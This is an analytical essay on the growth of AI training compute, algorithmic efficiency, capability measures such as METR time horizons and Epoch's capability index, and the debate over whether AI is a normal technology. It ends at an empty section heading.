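A developer can increase training compute by using faster chips, using more of them, or running them for longer. Epoch AI found that among the largest models since 2018, chip speed grew by 1.41× a year, the number of chips by 1.69× and the length of the run by 1.53×. On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplied factors into sums, faster chips contributed about a quarter of the growth, more chips about two fifths, and longer runs a third.

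More chips and longer runs both cost money, so it is more revealing to split the growth into spending and value for money. In Epoch AI's figures for November 2026, the cost of training grows by 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar by 1.49×. Together they give 3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2, close to the measured 5×. The share due to spending is then

log 3.5 / log 5.2 ≈ 76%,

which leaves about a quarter for better chips. The two rates cover slightly different periods. With the longer-run estimate of 1.35× for chips that Epoch AI uses elsewhere, the hardware share falls to about a fifth.

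Without the extra spending, training compute would be growing by about 1.49× a year, close to the 1.48× rate before 2010. The match is partly luck, given the uncertainty in both numbers, but it shows that chips are still improving at about the old pace and that AI left the old trend because budgets grew.

### Whether bought growth continues Moore's law

A defender of continuity can reply that Moore's law always took effort to sustain. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Steady exponential growth in chip density therefore needed an exponential increase in research effort, and faster exponential growth achieved with still more effort might seem to be the same thing on a larger scale.

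But the 18-fold rise in chip research took some four decades, a doubling about every ten years, while training costs double in under seven months. Research also makes every later chip cheaper, and that gain would remain if the research stopped, whereas a training budget pays for one model and the next model needs a larger budget.

Growth of this kind meets a limit much sooner. If a training run costs $1 billion and the cost grows 3.5× a year, a run would cost about $525 billion after five years. After a little over nine years, it would cost more than $100 trillion, roughly the output of the world economy. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* argues more generally that exponential growth in inputs becomes exponentially harder to sustain, although its author saw no sign yet of investment slowing.

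On balance, the growth in training compute since 2010 is a departure from Moore's law, although Moore's law made it affordable. Nobody could have paid for today's training runs at 1990 prices, but if cheaper chips had been the only source of growth, those runs would still be decades away. Decades of exponential progress in computing therefore explain why modern AI became possible better than they explain how quickly it arrived.

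### Better methods

Besides using more compute, researchers have learned to get more out of each operation. They usually measure this algorithmic progress by the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If reaching some score took 1,000 units of compute in one year and 125 units two years later, the requirement has halved three times, or once every eight months on average.

Eight months is in fact the estimate of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, with a 95% range of about 5 to 14 months. They collected results for 231 language models on standard collections of text and fitted them to a formula for the loss,

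L = A / N^α + B / D^β,

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. A larger model or more text lowers the loss. They then let N and D count for more each year, as if every model were bigger and had read more than it really had, and found the yearly increase that best fitted the data.

At that rate, efficiency would have grown 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, while physical compute grew roughly a million-fold. Ho and colleagues concluded that compute had contributed more to performance than methods had. They also warned that their data did not directly show a 22,000-fold gain, and that some methods might work well only at large scale.

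Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models, removed modern refinements one at a time, and measured how much more compute each model then needed. Most refinements had cut compute by less than a factor of two, and together they had cut it by less than a factor of ten. The savings also overlapped. The separate gains, including the gain from a new network design, multiply to 21.7×, but the combined gain was only 7.9×.

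The new design was the transformer, introduced in 2017, which lets each token draw directly on the other tokens in a passage. The leading design before it, the LSTM, reads text in order and carries a running summary. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9× at an easy target to 29× at a harder one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023 training runs gave an advantage of 352×. The second change was Chinchilla, a 2022 rule for dividing compute between model size and training text, which gave a further 3.7× gain at that scale. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, measured in logarithms.

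That total is about 3,360×, compared with Ho and colleagues' 22,000×. It relies on a long extrapolation from experiments whose largest model had about 29 million weights, so a small error in the slope would change the total a great deal. The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows is stronger than the evidence for the exact size of that advantage.

It also complicates the idea of a steady rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose nobody improves the transformer, and companies just train larger ones each year. Efficiency would appear to rise by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs of the same budget, because the gap widens with scale, but it would not rise at all when compared with the previous year's transformer. Part of what looks like continual invention may therefore be a few old inventions yielding larger gains as budgets grow, in which case spending accounts for even more of AI's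 progress than the compute figures suggest.

Other estimates differ widely because they hold different things fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price users pay for a given benchmark score has fallen by 5× to 10× a year, or about 3× after adjusting for competition and cheaper chips. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds both the data and the model size fixed and gets about 1.6×. At the other extreme, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracks the models that set new records for the least training compute needed to reach a given capability score.

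| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | about 1.6× | Training efficiency with data and model size fixed |
| Gundlach and colleagues | about 2.1× | Known innovations, extrapolated from small experiments |
| Ho and colleagues | about 2.8× | Compute needed for a given loss |
| *The Price of Progress* | about 3× | Cost of using a model with a given score, after removing cheaper chips |
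| MIRI | about 60× | Least training compute needed to reach a given capability score |

Better training text explains some of the gap between the low and high figures. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a small-scale experiment that paired old and new model recipes with old and new text collections, all dating from 2019 to 2025. The newer text, which is far larger and more carefully filtered, improved performance more than the newer recipes did. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that "algorithmic progress" may be the wrong name for most of these gains, and notes that relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. About 3× a year is a reasonable middle value, but it is too uncertain to support a precise forecast.

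### A chain of S-curves

The technologies behind the long trend in computing all ran into limits. Vacuum tubes could shrink only so far. In the mid-2000s, the clock speeds of processors stopped rising quickly because the chips ran too hot, and manufacturers began putting many processors on one chip. Kurzweil explains the smooth overall trend by arguing that each technology follows an S-curve, and a new one takes over as progress in the old one slows.

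This has an awkward consequence for forecasting, which the formula for an S-curve makes clear. If a quantity y has a ceiling K and starts out growing at a rate r, its growth rate later on is

r × (1 − y/K).

At a tenth of its ceiling, the quantity is still growing at 90% of its original rate. If it first doubled every six months, it now doubles every 6.7 months. That change is far too small to notice in data like those of Sevilla and colleagues, whose doubling times for the deep learning period range from about four months to nine. Yet the quantity will reach half its ceiling in only 19 months, and its growth rate will by then be half the original. A good fit to an exponential therefore gives very little warning of a slowdown.

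New technologies have taken over from old ones before, which is some evidence that it will happen again. But people study Moore's law because it kept going, and other trends ended when no new technology took over. Airliners became much faster until the 1960s, and today's fly at about the same speed as the airliners of that decade. A forecaster who extends a trend for fifteen years needs some idea of which technology will sustain it, and one who predicts that it will flatten needs an equally specific idea of what will limit it.

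Training compute contains a chain of this kind, since chip speed, the number of chips and the length of training runs each have their own limits. Run length is probably closest to its limit.

### How long the growth can last

A developer who wants a model ready by a certain date can start early with today's chips and methods, or wait and start with better ones. Suppose these improve together at a rate g. A run that lasts T years has to start T years before the deadline, so its useful output is proportional to

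T × e^(−gT),

which is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve by 3× a year and chips by 1.35×. This makes g the natural logarithm of 4.05, or about 1.4, and the best length 0.71 years, a little under nine months. Runs have been getting longer by about 1.4× a year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% range from 2025 to 2029. If nothing replaced that contribution, growth of 5× a year would drop to about 3.6×.

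Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but the supply is growing more slowly than their demand. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Leading companies have outpaced this growth by taking a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and their compute grew by 4× a year while the world total grew by 3×, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five, after which their compute could grow only as fast as the total.

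Raising the total that quickly would be very expensive. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and Epoch AI calculates that it would then have to more than double every year to sustain 4× growth. At the companies that do most of the building, spending is already growing faster than the cash coming in. The Next Web (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that capital spending at the largest cloud companies was growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on course to exceed cash flow in the third quarter. FactSet (2026) reports that the same five companies are turning to loans, new shares and leases for funding.

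Larger projects also take longer. A company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, but building a large data centre takes one to three years and a new chip factory four or five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year, and that investors will want to see returns before they pay for the next step. OpenAI's stock of computing was then growing 2.2× a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would have arrived around 2030, but the delays push it to about 2035. That starting rate now looks low, since Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the recent growth of OpenAI's compute spending at 3× a year and Anthropic's at 4×.

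Construction plans suggest that growth in the computing capacity of the largest site will slow slightly. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. On that trend, the largest site in January 2028 would have the capacity of about five million H100s, the Nvidia chip the industry uses as a standard unit. The largest site planned for that date, Meta's Hyperion, would have the capacity of 3.7 million. Sites of this size take about two years to build, so a larger, unannounced one is unlikely to open by then.

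In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations would be feasible by 2030, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. It identified electric power as the most likely limit, followed by chip production. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations by Epoch AI's estimate. If training runs grew 5× a year from there, they would reach the estimated 2030 limit in early 2029. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* nevertheless considers it likely that exponential growth will continue to 2030 on all the key trends. It lists investor sentiment, regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons it might not.

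Data is the hardest limit to judge. A comment in the forum discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* argues that text may already be running short for the compute available in 2026, and that the shortage will be much worse in 2028 to 2030. The Windows on Theory essay expresses doubt that there is a "data wall", since recent gains have mostly not come from more internet text. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow AI's acceleration but not stop it. The evidence is clearest for money, which seems likely to be the first of the four limits to take effect, perhaps around the end of the decade.

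If budgets stopped growing, training compute would still grow, because companies could keep adding chips for some years at a constant level of spending. In the long run, however, compute would grow only as fast as chips' performance per dollar, at 1.35× to 1.5× a year, about the same rate as before 2010. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, measured algorithmic progress would slow as well. Epoch AI thinks compute growth of 4× a year could outlast the present buildout only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

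## AI capability since 2022: steady line, change of slope or jump

Training compute and better methods are inputs to AI, but the continuity claim is ultimately about ability, and doubling compute doesn't produce a fixed gain in ability. Since 2022, several groups have tried to measure ability directly. Their evidence suggests a change of slope in 2024, with a smaller jump at about the same time, at least in mathematics and programming. The strength of this finding depends on how ability is measured, because a badly chosen scale can hide an acceleration or create a false one.

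### A test that runs out of room

The simplest measure of AI capability is the score on a fixed test. For several years the standard test was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from law to physics. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) reports that the yearly gain on MMLU fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. El Louadi interprets this as diminishing returns.

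But no score can pass 100%. Suppose a model starts at 50% and its odds of answering correctly improve by the same factor, about 2.7, every year. Its score rises to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, so the yearly gains are 23, 15, 7 and 3 points. The gains shrink by almost seven eighths even though the odds improve at a steady rate. Yearly gains on MMLU shrank by less than that, as we should expect when scores are close to the maximum.

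El Louadi also plots an "observed loss trajectory" that shows no acceleration between 2012 and 2025. That line is calculated from the growth of training compute, using a law under which loss falls smoothly as compute rises, so it could not have shown a sudden gain from a better method.

### How a capability index works

Researchers can get around the ceiling by combining easy and hard tests. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) puts many benchmarks on one scale using item response theory, a method examiners use to compare students who took different exams. An old model may fail almost all of a hard benchmark, and a new one may get almost everything right on an easy benchmark, but models in between have been tested on both, and their results link the two benchmarks.

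In its usual form, the method assumes that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the whole table of results. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. With a = 1, a model one unit above the question's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model two units above it 88%. The imaginary model in the MMLU example was therefore gaining exactly one unit of ability a year.

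The units are partly a matter of convention. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would change no predictions, because only the difference between them matters. Doubling both and halving *a* would also change nothing. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by assigning scores of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and 150 to GPT-5, a 2025 model.

The shape of the trend also depends partly on the choice of scale. As with Elo ratings in chess, an ability score that rises in a straight line means odds of success that grow exponentially, so "linear progress" and "exponential progress" can describe the same results. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that no measure of AI capability is a true interval scale, on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of warming.

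Lewis's point is correct, and it weakens any claim that rests only on the shape of one curve. It matters less when two groups of models cover the same range of a scale at different speeds, because relabelling the scale cannot make those speeds equal. It also matters less when measures with unrelated units change slope at the same time.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit with a meaning outside the test, which is human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results,

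chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a task takes a person and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The remaining number, h, is the agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the curve passes 50%. This is the item response formula again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones.

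A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so an experienced employee would often be quicker.

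In March 2025 METR estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By August, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and noted that none of this progress had involved a very large jump. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) then enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and repeated the estimate.

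| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | about 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | about 7× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | about 17× |

Part of the fall in doubling time from seven months to four or fewer comes from the change in test tasks. On the new set, two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower than before and GPT-5 scored 55% higher, which makes the line between them steeper. But the doubling time also falls from 196 to 109 days on the old tasks alone, so the new tasks can't explain most of the speed-up.

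The human times are another possible source of error, since METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had to estimate the others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with this uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler names one error that would change the doubling time and can't be checked with the public data. METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, in which case the long tasks are longer than METR's times suggest and the true trend is steeper.

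A more serious measurement problem appeared in early 2026, when models began to solve the hardest tasks. Cotra guessed in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, already measured about 12 hours, up from about five for Opus 4.5 less than three months earlier. But the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the horizon could have barely changed since Opus 4.5 or doubled nearly four times. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded in April that the apparent recent acceleration might be a statistical artifact. That doubt was fair for early 2026, but it doesn't apply to the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, which METR had measured with tasks that models still failed.

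### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether AI progress has followed a steady line or broken from it. It uses the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that require a model to write working code. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of these four measures.

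| Curve | Formula | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Steady progress |
| Separate lines | One line for reasoning models, one for the others | A jump, a change of slope, or both |
| Broken line | One line, or two that meet at a date the data select | A change of slope at most |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A slope that rises by the same amount each year |
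| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | A slope that keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + b e^(ct) | A slope that itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite value at the date t₀ |

The time horizon is on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means that task lengths grow exponentially, and the exponential curve means that they grow much faster than that.

A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a stiff one, so a good fit proves little. Epoch AI therefore judged each curve by its predictions. For the ECI, the researchers fitted all eight curves to models released up to June 2024, compared the predictions with later models, added one more model to the fit, and repeated the process until the data ran out. The main score was the typical error over the following six months. They also prepared the data in four ways, such as using only models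 that set a new record or only the main numbered releases of three large companies, and checked whether leaving out a single model would change which curve predicted best.

On three of the four measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit the data best. Reasoning models started above the old line and then improved two to three times as fast. That is both a jump in level and a change of slope, and the slope soon matters more. For example, if the old line rises by 10 points a year, and reasoning models start 5 points above it and gain 25 points a year, they are 20 points ahead after one year. That lead equals two years of progress at the old rate, with six months from the jump and eighteen from the steeper slope.

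The result has some weaknesses. Several of the smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine a precise growth rate. The curves look alike up to 2026 but soon separate, so the choice between them matters a great deal for forecasts. Epoch AI's researchers also knew how well reasoning models had done when they decided to fit them a separate line, so the test was not fully blind. And "reasoning" covers several changes that came within a few months of each other. Developers made heavier use of reinforcement learning, models began to write out their intermediate steps, and companies used more compute on each answer, which is another case of buying progress with a larger budget.

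WeirdML is the exception, with a single straight line predicting best and no sign of acceleration. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models arrived, so a real break could be hard to detect.

The other three measures mostly test mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best because a computer can check the answers. If companies improved fastest on such tasks, the set as a whole would exaggerate the general speed-up. The study is strong evidence for a break in those two fields, but almost no evidence either way about work that can't be graded automatically.

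### A model that predicts a plateau

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani proposed the opposite reading of METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They first fitted a single S-curve to the time horizons of fifteen leading models. Its inflection point, where an S-curve stops getting steeper, fell on 6 June 2025, so growth would already have begun to slow.

Their main model multiplies two S-curves. In simplified form,

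horizon = base ability × (1 + reasoning ability),

where each ability follows its own S-curve over time and the second counts only for reasoning models. Base ability comes from larger models and more data. When it began to flatten, reasoning was just taking off, and the product of the two kept growing as if nothing had happened. On this account the smooth exponential is an accident of timing. Ge and colleagues estimated that base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off, unless a new breakthrough of similar size comes along.

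They also prove a theorem about a product of k S-curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced. Early on, the product grows like e^(kx), where x is time. The growth rate falls each time a curve flattens, and growth stops after the last one does. In this idealized version the percentage growth rate can only decline, which is hard to reconcile with doubling times that fell from 196 days to 89. The model they fitted avoids this problem because the "1 +" in its formula lets a new technology add little at first and a great deal later.

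The two-curve model fits METR's past data somewhat better than METR's exponential does, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this is weak support for their model. They measured the error in minutes, so the few longest horizons dominate the result, while METR fitted its line to logarithms, which give every doubling equal weight. The two-curve model also has more adjustable numbers, and they tested it on the same data they had used to fit it. METR avoids S-curves for a related reason: tiny changes in early data can move the estimated ceiling enormously.

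Ge and colleagues asked readers to judge the forecasts by later data, and both of their forecasts have done badly against it. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The single curve has its inflection point in mid-2025, when the best models had horizons of 1.5 to 2 hours, so it implies a ceiling of 3 to 4 hours. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was already above that ceiling in late 2025, and for Opus 4.6 even the lower end of the interval is above it.

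METR's old exponential trend stood at about three hours in November 2025 and would have reached six or seven by July 2026. In the two-curve model, reasoning ability could at most double after its inflection point and base ability had little room left to grow, so the plateau should lie somewhere around 13 hours. In November 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026), citing The Information, reported that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months. The measured horizon is about three times the predicted plateau, though the comparison is rough because METR used a new set of longer tasks for that estimate.

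The weaker claim that continued growth needs new ideas is still plausible. A third S-curve may have driven progress in 2026, just as Moore's law passed from one technology to the next. But if proponents of the theory can add another curve after every missed forecast, they can't use it to predict when the slowdown will come.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the hardest model to classify. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Anthropic had been tracking its own models with a version of the ECI that includes internal benchmarks, so its scores don't match Epoch AI's. Earlier scores had risen along a nearly straight line. Opus 4.6, from early February, scored roughly 153 on Anthropic's chart, and Mythos Preview scored roughly 161. At the earlier rate of about 15.5 points a year, that eight-point gain would have taken about six months instead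 of two.

By the formula for the size of a jump, Mythos Preview was therefore about four months ahead of trend. That is far below the ten-year threshold for even a moderate discontinuity in the historical cases. It seemed large because people in the field had come to expect steady progress, and because four months is a long time when the leading models change every few weeks.

Whether the slope changed as well depends on where the old line ends. Anthropic tried two break points:

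| New trend starts at | Earlier rate | Later rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 points a year | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 points a year | 67.4 points a year | 4.28 |

Moving the break by one model more than doubles the apparent acceleration. With the later break, the new slope covers only two months and depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview. A single high point at the end of a series can always produce a steep line if the line is short enough, so the ratio of 4.28 is mostly the same jump expressed as a rate.

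Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend. This doesn't prove that Mythos Preview was an outlier, because Opus 4.7 probably belonged to a smaller and cheaper class of model, and Anthropic had finished most of the work on it before Mythos Preview could have helped. The rule for choosing data also determines in advance whether the trend includes Mythos Preview. A trend drawn through record-setting models includes it and leaves out Opus 4.7, which set no record, while one drawn through numbered public releases would do the reverse.

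Later releases have fit the lower ratio better. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that progress since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3. That estimate is close to 1.86 and well below 4.28, though Anthropic redacted from the assessment most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mythos Preview now looks like an early and somewhat exaggerated sign of a real change of slope.

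### Why measurement is getting harder

When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR could add longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. Two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If horizons double every four months, they will pass 32 hours only four months after they pass 16.

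On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The researchers added much longer tasks to the suite, as well as open-ended ones that call for judgement. The exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers. Results on the open-ended tasks were weaker, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

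Even there, METR saw improvement, rating the evaluations that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 designed as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year before. But these grades only rank results. Nobody can say whether the step from "clearly below" to "borderline" is larger or smaller than the next one, so nobody can calculate a slope or tell whether it has changed. The difficulty that Lewis raises about all capability scales is worst here, on the work that matters most for AI research. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish.

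Measured AI capability depends heavily on the choice of task, as results from ordinary work show. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such internal figures with time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores. For the same models at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

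If the gap stayed at 33 times, every point on the chart would be lower but the doubling time would be unchanged, as with a uniform error in the human times. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to settle this, and some of the tasks may have been impossible for anyone, as Naam also discusses. If the gap does keep widening, part of the faster growth since 2024 applies only to tasks that computers can grade.

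## AI beside earlier technologies and the long record of economic growth

Average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electric light, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time without visibly changing the rate, as the economist Charles Jones points out in a paper summarized on the blog Conversable Economist (2026). Over thousands of years, however, the growth rate of the world economy has risen from almost nothing to several per cent a year. Economists who expect AI to leave growth near 2% and those who expect it to make growth explode can therefore both claim to be continuing a trend.

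This is a problem for the third premise of the continuity claim, that what continues a trend is not a break with it. The premise can't be applied until its defenders choose a trend. Even the slower trend, growth of 2% a year, allows a great deal of change, because it doubles income every 35 years and multiplies it about twentyfold in 150. The share of American workers who farm, for example, fell from about half in 1870 to less than 2% now.

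### How an invention reaches the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor base their case for treating AI as a normal technology on how long an invention takes to change the way people work. They divide the process into four stages: researchers improve the methods, companies turn them into products, early users learn what the products are good for, and finally whole organizations and laws adapt. Each stage limits how fast change can happen, and the last is the slowest.

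In his 2026 keynote, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan applied this scheme to programming. The models improved quickly, and companies built coding agents on them. Engineers then found that casually asking an agent for a whole program was a poor way to make reliable software, and developed more careful methods. Narayanan thinks the last stage has not really started. He speculates that in this stage companies might write their own software, tailored to each team, and have much less need for separate software firms. He expects this reorganization to take decades.

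Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI's effects will be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their theory. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they complain that their essay gained supporters after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. The change of slope in measured capability since 2024 is likewise not evidence against their theory, which has to be tested by looking at adoption.

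Their main historical example is electricity, which economists call a general-purpose technology because it spread through most of the economy and needed many complementary inventions. The economic historian Paul David described its adoption in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were wondering why computers had not raised productivity. Thomas Edison opened New York's first central power station in 1882. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they reached about half only around 1920. Manufacturing productivity then surged during the 1920s, some forty years after the power station opened.

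The delay came from the design of existing factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines, so builders packed the machines around the shafts on several floors. Once each machine had its own motor, an owner could arrange the machines in the order of the work, in a cheaper building on one floor. But an owner whose old building was still sound had little reason to abandon it, and much of the gain came only when companies built new factories.

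The delay is not always forty years, though. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts it at about twenty years for computers. It also notes that AI might speed up its own adoption by handling regulatory paperwork, which electricity could not do. And AI companies can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people on the day they finish it, through devices those people already own.

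Narayanan and Kapoor accept this last point but distinguish deployment, which gives people access, from diffusion, which changes what they do. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently had only 200 million a year later. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. In surveys of American doctors, the share who used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access has probably sped up diffusion slightly by removing one of the steps.

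Slow diffusion protects people less well against misuse. In May 2026, replying to the journalist Derek Thompson's criticism of their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that an attacker doesn't have to reorganize a company before doing harm. Their argument about misuse relies on society's ability to strengthen its defences. Thompson agrees with them about jobs and growth but considers AI abnormal in its dangers, some of which its own developers can't foresee. A technology can be ordinary by one measure and exceptional by another. Nuclear weapons, for example, enormously increased explosive power with no clear jump in cost-effectiveness.

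### The exchange with the AI 2027 forecasters

The best-known opposing view is *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses humans. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, their reply to the essay, the forecasters say they expect such a self-improvement loop to begin within two to ten years. They think it would make Narayanan and Kapoor's judgements about what AI can't do irrelevant.

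Narayanan and Kapoor answered that self-improvement would not remove the main obstacles, which they think lie outside the computer. In a footnote, they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They define strong artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that strong AGI will not be normal at all if companies develop and deploy it within a decade.

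So their dispute is narrower than the titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can develop strong AGI in a laboratory, because an AI would have to learn many jobs by doing them and could only get that experience slowly in the real world. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* focuses on this assumption and considers what follows if nobody can develop AGI "in an ivory tower". The AI 2027 forecasters think today's methods lead to strong AGI, and in the joint statement their median dates for it ranged from 2030 to 2035.

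Both sides also agreed in the statement that AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that it might still fail at booking a flight at the end of 2029. They expected the world of early 2029 to look much like that of 2025, with AI still unable to discover new science independently. That last forecast already looks too cautious, at least for mathematics, because OpenAI's agents found a proof about fluid flow in 2026. Both groups underestimated the pace of research despite their opposite views of the future, which suggests that their agreement is little guarantee that a forecast is right.

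### Why automating half the work may change little

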